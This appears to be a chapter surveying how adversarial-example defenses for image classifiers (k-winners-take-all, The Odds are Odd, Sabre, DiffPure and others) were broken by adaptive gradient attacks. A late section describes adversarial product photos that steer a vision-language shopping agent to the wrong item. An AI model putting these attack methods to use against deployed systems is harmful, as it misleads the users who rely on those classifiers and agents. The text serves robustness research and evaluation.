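The k-winners-take-all defense illustrates this warning well because its creators set out to stop gradient attacks without removing adversarial examples. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated". They knew that attackers had broken earlier defenses that obfuscated gradients, and wanted to make the gradient undefined instead of hidden.

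Their only change was to the activation function, which decides what each layer passes to the next. The usual one, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. Theirs keeps the *k* largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(u)_j=\begin{cases}u_j & \text{if } u_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer produces 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and *k* is 2. The activation keeps the first two values and sets the others to zero. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 4 and the third by −4, the second contributes 8.04. If a tiny change to the image then raises the third value to 2.02, it replaces the second, and the contribution jumps from 8.04 to −8.08. The gradient at the original image doesn't reflect this jump, because the activation had set the third value to zero.

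A swap in one layer can cause more swaps in later ones. The loss surface therefore has many small pieces with jumps between them, and a gradient is valid only on the piece where it was computed. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, a small change to the input almost always alters which values the layer keeps, unless the change only scales the input up or down. Training still works because small changes to the weights cause far fewer jumps.

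They also considered BPDA but knew of no smooth approximation of the activation. They argued that one would fail anyway, because every layer would need it and the errors would quickly add up.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the defense's creators reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Both networks kept only the largest 10% of each layer's values. The tests used standard attacks with 20 to 40 steps, plus adversarial examples transferred from an independently trained copy of the network. The creators called this transfer attack the strongest black-box attack, but networks with the same design can work quite differently inside after separate training. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claimed accuracy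 of 50% or lower. *Beware the Black-Box* adds that the creators did not consider an attacker who has the training data and can query the model.

Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down without a clear trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss near unaltered images and found that it jumped repeatedly even when they changed an image by at most 0.1%.

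The solution was to measure the slope over a wider area. Let δ be random noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and let *L*_σ(*x*) be the average of *L*(*x* + δ). The averaged loss is smooth even where *L* jumps, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[\delta\,\big(L(x+\delta)-L(x-\delta)\big)\right]$$

Each draw compares the loss on opposite sides of the image, so the result includes the jumps. The same idea works on the rounded classifier from the first section. Its gradient at 0.45 is zero, but its loss is 0.92 at 0.53 and 0.51 at 0.37. Dividing the difference by the distance of 0.16 gives a slope of about 2.5, which correctly tells the attacker to increase *x*. (The 2020 paper prints its formula with gradients in place of the two losses, although its text describes the comparison of losses. Averaging gradients alone would miss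 the jumps.)

The attack ran for 100 steps with σ set to the budget of 8/255. The study reports 20,000 draws per step, but Gao and colleagues list 1,000 for the same attack. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

Adversarial training without k-winners-take-all keeps more than 40% accuracy, so adding this activation removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. This is probably because the attack used in training was too weak, as with thermometer encoding.

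### The Odds are Odd

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector that needs only the classifier's scores. They expected random noise to barely affect the scores of an ordinary image but to change those of an adversarial example considerably.

Let *y* be the class the model predicts, *i* another class and *z* the scores. The detector adds many draws of noise δ to the image and computes how far class *i* catches up with class *y* on average:

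$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}=\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta))-(z_i(x)-z_y(x))\big]$$

If this exceeds a threshold for any class *i*, the detector rejects the image. The thresholds are set so that the detector rejects only a fixed share of ordinary images.

Tramèr and colleagues split the statistic into two parts:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

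The first part, *s*₁, is large if noise often makes the model switch to another class. The second part, *s*₂, is the predicted class's lead without noise, and it is large if the model is overconfident. An adversarial example can trigger the detector through either part. The numbers below are invented to show how.

| Input | *s*₁ (noise sensitivity) | *s*₂ (confidence) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | −3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
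| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| PGD | −12 | 20 | 8 |
| PGD with EOT | −16 | 20 | 4 |
| Attack that copies an ordinary image's scores | −3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

An attack that minimizes the change to an image stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back. PGD goes much farther and gives the wrong class an unusually large lead. Noise then reduces that lead, and the detector detects the drop.

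Roth and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with EOT, because their detector is random. EOT solved the problem of randomness and made the wrong label hold up better under noise, which lowers *s*₁. But the attack's objective didn't match the attacker's goal. It still favored making the classifier as confident as possible, so *s*₂ stayed abnormally high.

A successful attack needs an adversarial example that is as confident and as resistant to noise as an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an unaltered image *x_t* from another class and used PGD to minimize

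$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This pulls all the scores toward those of a normal image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the detector caught 17% of these attacks, compared with the claimed detection rate of 71.4%. A slower version that used ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies of each image caught only 10%. Because it ran more checks, each threshold had to be looser to avoid rejecting too many ordinary images.

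The attackers then applied EOT to the new objective. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector's detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which it rejects ordinary images. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently published a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

High-confidence adversarial examples had evaded the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, but this detector caught them because of their high confidence. Recognizing the typical output of one attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize adversarial examples in general. Tramèr and colleagues left open the possibility that the detector would do better when paired with an adversarially trained classifier, since copying another image's scores is hard on such a classifier.

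### Sabre

Four years later, reviewers were still missing similar mistakes. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted Diallo and Patras's defense Sabre for its 2024 meeting. Sabre filters an input to remove adversarial noise and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre, compared with 29% against the previous best defense. They also wrote that Sabre was nearly as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones.

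Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that Sabre's developers had not tried an attack designed for their defense. In a reply that Carlini printed in full, they explained that by "adaptive" they meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input, and that they had left attacks designed for Sabre to future work.

The published results already showed that something was wrong. Carlini (2024), *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, uses the example of MNIST, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same plain gray square, so any classifier must guess and, with ten classes, will be right about 10% of the time. The Sabre paper reported over 60% accuracy at this budget. The error-correcting codes in the 2020 study had likewise kept nearly 40%, and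 their creators had taken the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking.

Sabre also seemed to become more accurate under attack. On a set of spoken commands, it got 83.57% of unaltered recordings right and 95.68% of those altered by 20 steps of PGD. Diallo and Patras replied that the filter also removes noise from ordinary recordings. Carlini answered that leaving the recording alone would then be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper. Diallo and Patras agreed that the argument about the gray square was sound in theory but said that an attack might not find such a change. That is true, but it means their figures measured how well the attacks searched rather than how robust Sabre was.

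The cause was in the test code. Sabre's filter already had a useful gradient, but the code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced that gradient with the identity function's. Diallo and Patras said they did this to ensure the system was differentiable. Carlini changed one line to remove the wrapper and reran the original test. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell below 5% with the original 7 steps and to 0% with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, it also fell to 0%.

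Diallo and Patras then released three more versions of the code, and Carlini broke each one:

| Version | Problem with the gradient | Change to the attack | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unnecessary BPDA | Removed it | 0% accuracy |
| 2 | Faulty rounding step | Added BPDA around the rounding | 0% accuracy |
| 3 | Rounding to eight levels, so the gradient was zero | Skipped the rounding while searching | 0% accuracy, from about 90% |
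| 4 | PGD steps raised accuracy | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% accuracy |

The rounding step in the second version was supposed to be differentiable. Written out, the code turns a scaled pixel value *u* into

$$\lfloor u\rfloor - c\,u \quad\text{or}\quad \lfloor u\rfloor + 1 - c\,u$$

depending on which way it rounds, where *c* is a small constant. The output is nearly the right whole number, but its slope is −*c*. Real rounding goes up as *u* increases, so this gradient sent PGD away from the adversarial examples. Carlini called it the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen.

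The rounding offered some real protection on MNIST, where the second version turned every pixel black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, and a change of 0.3 can't push those across the midpoint. Carlini's attack succeeded on 21% of images, compared with 13% for an earlier defense that only rounded the pixels, so Sabre's other parts seem to have weakened the defense. When Carlini changed the rounding to steps of 0.1, the attack succeeded every time.

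Diallo and Patras told Carlini that rounding was a necessary part of Sabre that they had accidentally left out of the released code. They later said that the fourth version, which has no rounding, matched their original experiments. Carlini doubted this, because the fourth version scored 100% under the supplied PGD test but the paper had reported 93%. This account of the later versions comes from Carlini alone, since the printed reply covers only the first critique. Carlini was not certain why the gradient pointed the wrong way in the fourth version. Diallo and Patras did not check the adversarial examples he sent them.

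### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a more interesting defense and tested it more carefully. The defense has two main parts. First, the model receives four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and changes in contrast and color. Second, the model makes a prediction at each of its layers and combines these predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the last layer predict "car" instead of "dog", the earlier layers mostly still predict "dog".

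A plain average would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the others. CrossMax is an alternative that first subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores, and takes the median for each class, or the third-highest score when it combines layers.

For example, suppose three predictors give "dog" and "car" scores of (5, 2), (4, 3) and (0, 30). The average scores are 3 for "dog" and 11.7 for "car", so averaging would output "car" because of the third predictor alone. After CrossMax's first step, the scores are (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−30, 0). The second step changes nothing because the highest score in each class is already zero. The median scores are 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so CrossMax outputs "dog".

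An attacker now has to fool several layers at once, which may be harder. But CrossMax also makes the gradient less useful. The median depends on one predictor at a time, and which predictor that is can change as the scores change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. The problem resembles the one with nearest neighbors and k-winners-take-all, where the gradient describes the current selection but not what happens when the selection changes.

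Their strongest version without adversarial training reached 71.88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The CIFAR-100 figure was more than 5 points above the best adversarially trained model. They tested with AutoAttack's mode for random models. Sitawarin and colleagues had found that this mode can miss nearly all the adversarial examples that fool a random defense. The CIFAR-10 test also used only 128 images, so chance alone could shift the result by about 8 points either way.

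The same results table lists lower accuracies next to the headline figures. After the second of AutoAttack's two attacks, the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy was 37.32%, below the record it had supposedly beaten. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the model's score when it sees the attacked images again. The headline figures are probably higher because some images that fooled the model once did not fool it on a new random draw.

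They were also confident because, when they optimized images against their model, the changes looked like the target class instead of noise. They suggested that a model with this property will also be robust.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, acknowledged that this looked convincing but attributed most of the measured robustness to gradient masking, caused by the defense's randomness and the way it combines predictions. The paper's first version reported that standard adaptive techniques had reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

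That result was wrong too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traced the error to the attack code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and the code limited each round's change relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The largest change was therefore 8/255 after one round and about 15.8/255 after two, and it could reach 160/255 after twenty. Fort published an example with a plainly visible change of 83/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake within days of hearing about it in December 2024.

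With the budget enforced, Zhang and colleagues still reduced the defense's accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The bug had made the attack look stronger than it was, but the defense lost most of its claimed robustness even after the correction.

Fort objects that the original attack targeted a weaker demonstration model. In a preliminary test of a stronger version, Fort used an attack that stayed within the budget and measured a robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The defense may therefore provide some real robustness. But the measured accuracy is only an upper bound, and it is less than half the original claim and well below the roughly 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model.

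Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures of the defense, because they change what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the model, calling a picture of a house a road and a picture of the sea a mountain. This challenges the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label, and Fort's argument is plausible for very small, blurry pictures. But two selected images are not enough to estimate how often this happens or how much of the drop in accuracy it could explain.

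### Defenses published since 2025

Some recent papers include stronger attacks on their own defenses. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that looks for unusual changes between a network's layers, then attacks the detection score directly, using BPDA to keep gradients flowing through the whole system. With the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%. Readers learned of this modest result from the original paper instead of a later rebuttal.

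*Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that clean an image by compressing and reconstructing it. Adaptive attacks exposed gradient masking in one of them, Hyperprior. Two others, whose reconstructions look more realistic, lost only a little accuracy. PGD with the true gradient was the best attack on one of these, or close to it, which is some evidence that the gradient was useful. But at a larger budget of 16/255, BPDA with a neural network as the stand-in sometimes did better, so PGD with the true gradient was missing some adversarial examples.

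*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) is a less settled case. It reports that a random defense had 76.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 86.81% on unaltered images. Accuracy was 76.63% under AutoAttack's mode for random models and 81.81% under the query-based attack Square. The paper treats Square's weaker result as a good sign, since a gradient attack should do more damage than one without gradients. But randomness hampers query-based attacks in particular, so Square could do worse even if the gradients were poor. The paper also acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further.

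The same mistake has appeared in privacy research. A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct training data, such as photographs of faces, from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that researchers had developed defenses that alter the gradients these attacks depend on, but still tested them with fixed attacks and settings. Some of these defenses had seemed to protect privacy without making the model easier to fool with adversarial examples, but the usual tradeoff between privacy and robustness largely returned once the attacks were adapted.

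## Cleaning images with diffusion models

Defense-GAN belongs to a family of defenses called purification, which use a generative model to clean an input before an ordinary classifier processes it. The approach is attractive because defenders don't have to retrain the classifier or guess which attack to prepare for. But it is hard to test, because the cleaning is usually a long computation and the attacker needs a gradient through all of it.

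### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a model that goes through an image in order and predicts each color value from the ones before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Adversarial images usually had much lower probability than clean ones, even when no color value had changed by more than 3%. PixelDefend therefore replaces each color value, one at a time, with the most probable value within 16 steps of the original. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%.

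Those attacks targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, which took about ten hours for 100 images. The gradient vanished, and the attack returned the original images unchanged. This did not test the defense, but they took it as evidence that adversarial examples are hard to find. To their credit, they promised to release their code and invited others to try.

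Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, which avoids computing gradients through the long chain, to cut PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%. Song and colleagues had also reported 70% accuracy with PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network, but Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend added no robustness beyond that of multi-step adversarial training alone.

### DiffPure

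A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. It normally starts from pure noise and takes away a little at a time until a picture appears. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which uses only the last part of this process. It first adds noise to the input *x*:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

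Here ε is random Gaussian noise, not the budget, and α falls as the noise level *t*\* rises. The model then removes the noise in many small steps, most of which also add a little fresh noise. Finally, the classifier labels the result.

For CIFAR-10, the noise level corresponds to 100 of the model's 1,000 steps. With the usual settings, α is about 0.90 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41/255, roughly five times the attacker's budget. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise never widens the statistical gap between clean and adversarial images, but the gap may not close completely, and too much noise also destroys the picture.

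"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. With DiffPure, the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 network, was 70.64% under attack on 512 test images. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, trained without extra data, had 65.24%. BPDA was a weaker attack in this test, leaving DiffPure's accuracy at 81.40%.

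In a side experiment, Nie and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising steps. Accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They concluded that randomness protects the model and suggested adding more. The randomness might also have weakened the attack used in the test. The experiment doesn't show whether it did, particularly since a different random sampling method scored only 38.54%.

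### Three ways to compute the gradient

Let *D* be one denoising step, so that *x*ₜ₋₁ = *D*(*x*ₜ, *z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is the fresh noise. The chain rule carries the gradient back through that step:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=J_D(x_t,z_t)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

The Jacobian *J_D* depends on all the values the network computes inside the step. Ordinary backpropagation stores these values for every step until they are used, so memory use grows with the number of steps. When Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried ordinary backpropagation on another purifier in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, they ran out of memory beyond 150 steps on one small image.

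Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method. It treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction, rebuilding each intermediate image and computing the gradient along the way. This needs very little memory, but the rebuilt images are only as accurate as the solver. When the solver is inaccurate, the method computes the gradient from images that the purifier never produced. In an exaggerated example, each step subtracts a tenth of the current value, so 1 becomes 0.9. Going back, the solver adds a tenth of the current value and gets 0.99. After 100 steps forward and 100 back, it has 0.37 instead of 1.

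Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fit in memory. The resulting gradient is exact for the surrogate but only approximates the gradient of the real purifier.

Gradient checkpointing saves only the image and the noise at each step and discards the network's intermediate results. The computer then works backward one step at a time, reloading the image, rerunning the step with the same noise and computing its gradient. Du and colleagues confirmed that the result matched the ordinary gradient to within about one part in a million. Memory use on the graphics processor stayed constant as the number of steps grew, and the running time about doubled. Engineers had known the technique since 2016, so an exact test of DiffPure was possible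 in principle when it appeared, though one full test took Du and colleagues nine days.

They compared the three methods on DiffPure, using PGD with 20 draws per step. The last two columns give robust accuracy when the defense purifies each attacked image once, and when it purifies the image fifty times and averages the classifier's scores.

| Gradient | Time per image | One run | Fifty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
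| Adjoint method | 23 minutes | 88.33% | 91.67% |
| Surrogate process | 4 minutes | 50.39% | 50.59% |
| Checkpointing | 18 minutes | 43.53% | 41.76% |

The adjoint figures deserve less weight than the others. They are well above the 70.64% that Nie and colleagues measured with the same kind of gradient, so differences in the code or attack settings probably matter too. The sample was also smaller than the 510 images used for the other two rows. The paper reports 100 images, but the percentages fit a sample of 60.

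### DiffPure's falling accuracy

Lee and Kim changed both the gradient and the attack. The top left number below comes from the original test, and they measured the other three.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | 63.60% | 46.84% |

Together, the two changes lowered accuracy by almost 24 points, but neither did much alone. PGD with EOT was no better than AutoAttack when the gradient was poor, and the better gradient lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 7 points. A tester who tried the two improvements separately could easily have concluded that DiffPure was as robust as claimed.

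Other defenses lost even more robust accuracy. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%, and DISCO, which rebuilds images without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero. The clearest evidence against the adjoint method came from SODEF, which adds a neural ODE block to a classifier and is small enough for ordinary backpropagation. The underlying classifier had 53.69% robust accuracy. Tests with adjoint gradients suggested that SODEF raised this to 57.76%, but tests with exact gradients showed that SODEF lowered it to 49.28%.

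Lee and Kim then proposed their own improved purifier. *Keep It Real* objects that they tested it only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure and designed no new attack for it.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, then attacked DiffPure with checkpointed gradients, followed by Du and colleagues in May 2026.

| Test | Gradient | Attack steps | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
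| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 200 | 512 | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Checkpointing | 200 | 512 | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues, one run | Checkpointing | 100 | 510 | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, fifty runs | Checkpointing | 100 | 510 | 42.75% |

With about 500 images, chance can shift a result by roughly 4 points either way. The drop from 70.64% is far larger than that, but the last four rows are too close to show a continuing decline. Li and colleagues did find a gap when they compared two methods on the same set-up, where Lee and Kim's method left 51.13% accuracy and Li's left 45.83%. The tests by Nie, by Lee and Kim, and by Du all used a WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

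Averaging over fifty runs raised accuracy on unaltered images from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy, because averaging makes the answer that most runs give nearly certain, whether it is right or wrong. Averaging also makes the measurement steadier. When Du and colleagues tested the same 60 images three times, their results ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one run and from 55.00% to 58.33% with fifty.

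They also attacked a discrete version of the purifier, which uses a different diffusion network and a fixed series of steps. Its robust accuracy was 40.20% with one run and 35.29% with fifty. On ImageNet, at a smaller budget of 4/255, the robust accuracy of DiffPure with a ResNet-50 fell from a reported 40.93% to 22%, though this test used only 100 images.

DiffPure's original lead over adversarial training has therefore disappeared for ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy of 42.75% is close to the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model and far below the current record of 73.71%. But better gradients have so far made little difference when the attacker is instead limited to changes of 0.5 in Euclidean distance. DiffPure still had 77.65% accuracy against these attacks with fifty runs, almost the same as the 78.58% in the original paper.

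Only some new purifiers get the stronger test. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses exact gradients with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *NADD* (2026) relies on a surrogate process. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) uses BPDA with EOT because backpropagating through the purifier takes too much computation. In Du and colleagues' tests on images, DiffPure kept 80% to 86% accuracy under that attack, about twice its accuracy under exact gradients. The error in the audio result may be smaller, but the result needs a stronger test before anyone relies on it.

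### An energy-based purifier

The largest drop in Du and colleagues' study involved a defense that Hill had helped to create in 2021. An energy-based model gives every image a number *U*, its energy, which is low for realistic images. The purifier repeats the following step 1,500 times, moving the image toward lower energy and adding a little noise *z*:

$$x^{(k+1)}=x^{(k)}-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U(x^{(k)})+\eta z_k$$

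The original test used BPDA with EOT and found 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Du and colleagues used exact gradients and measured 7.84% with one run and 6.08% with fifty.

These figures are for a retrained model, however. Each step contains the gradient of *U*, so the attacker needs the derivative of a gradient. The Jacobian of one step is

$$I-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla^2U(x^{(k)})$$

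The original network used an activation function made of two straight lines. Its second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix *I*. The exact gradient is therefore the same as the one BPDA uses, and it contains no information about how the purifier's output changes with the image. The rounded classifier had the same problem, because its exact derivative was correct but useless.

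Du and colleagues trained a new model with a smooth activation function similar in shape to the original. The two models performed similarly under BPDA, the weak attack, with the smooth one scoring 49.80% and the original 53.50%. The original is probably as vulnerable as the smooth model, but the study doesn't show this directly. An attacker could test this by running the original purifier forward and using the smooth model for the gradients.

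### What the remaining accuracy means

The best attacks lower DiffPure's accuracy to a little over 40%, and the history of these defenses suggests that a better attack will lower it again. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, lowered the accuracy of one version of DiffPure to 0.0%. DiffBreak makes smooth changes that denoising does not easily remove. But it limits them by how similar the image looks to the original, not by a standard budget such as 8/255, so the result doesn't show how accurate DiffPure would be within that budget.

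Li and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. Their attack left 45.83% accuracy, and this changed little when they doubled the number of draws per step (45.64%) or the number of steps (46.16%). This shows that their attack had stopped improving, but it doesn't rule out a stronger one, since PGD on the rounded classifier would not have improved with more steps either.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) first tested the usual explanation for the measured robustness, that the purifier moves an attacked image back toward the clean one. They found that it moves the image farther away. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purifiers rarely restore the original. According to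 that paper, BPDA's assumption that the output is close to the input works well for blurring or JPEG compression but fails for diffusion purifiers, because they change even clean images considerably.

Liu and Wei trace the measured robustness to two sources. One is compression, in which the purifier maps slightly different versions of an image to nearly the same output if the random draws stay the same. After purification, the versions' typical distance from the center of their group fell from 1.00 to 0.24. An average change of 8/255 would reach the classifier as about 2/255. This protection is real and doesn't depend on confusing the attacker.

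The other source is randomness. When the random draws varied, the outputs spread out to a typical distance of 3.28, and the draws caused about 170 times as much variance as the changes to the input did. An adversarial change tuned to one draw is therefore poorly suited to another. The correlation between changes tuned to two different draws averaged only 0.08, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction.

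Liu and Wei describe EOT as a kind of transfer attack because the attacker optimizes against the average of many draws, but the defense classifies the image with a single new draw. On average, an EOT perturbation had a correlation of 0.17 with the perturbation built for the draw used in the test.

Their geometric argument explains why such a low correlation matters. They assume that the harmful changes around an image lie close to one direction, so that only movement in that direction counts. Let γ be the distance to the decision boundary in that direction, ρ the correlation between the attacker's change and that direction, and ε the length of the change. The attack succeeds if

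$$\rho\,\varepsilon > \gamma$$

With ρ = 0.17, this happens only if a perfectly aimed attack would have needed less than about a sixth of the budget. A better-aimed attack should therefore lower accuracy further. Accuracy was 23.7% when the attacker knew the draw in advance. The next section covers that case.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) goes further and concludes that diffusion purifiers cannot remove adversarial changes and rely on randomness to avoid effective attacks. That conclusion seems too strong, given the compression that Liu and Wei measured.

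Liu and Wei describe the part that comes from randomness as gradient masking, but this is debatable. Under the usual threat model, the attacker cannot know the next draw and so cannot tailor a change to it. The best option is a single change that works on as many draws as possible. If this shared change correlates poorly with the ideal change for each draw, that doesn't prove a better shared change exists. If none exists, some of the remaining accuracy is real against an attacker who gets only one attempt.

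There is still some reason to expect a better attack. Liu and Wei's own EOT attack left accuracy at 59.3%, well above where Li and colleagues' attack left it, so stronger attacks probably already have a correlation above 0.17. None of the attacks that Liu and Wei tried without knowing the draw had a correlation much above 0.2, so they predicted how better-aimed attacks would perform but did not measure it. Attacks that measure and maximize success across many draws would be a more useful test than running the current ones for longer.

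### Purifiers on web pages read by an agent

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues studied purification on web pages instead of small photographs. Their agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a shop page with five products and picks the one the user asked for. The attacker controls the photo of one wrong product and tries to make the agent choose it. The attack budget is 64/255, so people can see the changes but still recognize the products.

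Most of the tests used a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the areas that the vision model attends to most. Lin and colleagues shortened it to four denoising steps and ran it on overlapping tiles at the page's full resolution. The original version shrinks the whole input to 256 × 256 pixels, which lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points for the tiled version.

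The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages. "Clean cost" is the accuracy lost on unattacked pages.

| Defense | Clean cost | Attacker doesn't know the defense | Attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Same noise level everywhere | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
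| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |

Knowing the defense helped the attacker considerably in every case, but the diffusion purifiers kept much more accuracy than JPEG compression did. With only 60 pages, the 95% interval for the 57.5% figure is wide, from 45% to 70%.

The adaptive attack was also fairly light. It took 60 steps and averaged two draws per step, while the strongest CIFAR-10 tests used 100 to 200 steps with 20 draws per step. Lin and colleagues also continued the attack to 180 steps and checked that accuracy did not rise when the attacker had a larger budget. They describe the adaptive figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds. The 80.8% for the noisier version is the most promising figure in the table, so testing it with more draws matters most.

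## Randomized smoothing and the attacker who tries again

The noise in DiffPure makes attacks harder to build, but a test can only give an upper bound on DiffPure's robust accuracy. Randomized smoothing uses noise to prove a lower bound. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs an ordinary classifier *f* on each, and answers with the most common class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the strongest guarantee that Gaussian noise allows without further knowledge of *f*.

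The smoothed classifier *g* is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each color value. Raising σ makes larger guarantees possible but lowers accuracy. The method works with any *f*, though in practice *f* has to train on noisy images to recognize them.

### The certified radius

Let *p_A* be the probability that *f* gives the most likely class under this noise, and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer after any change to the image whose Euclidean length is less than

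$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

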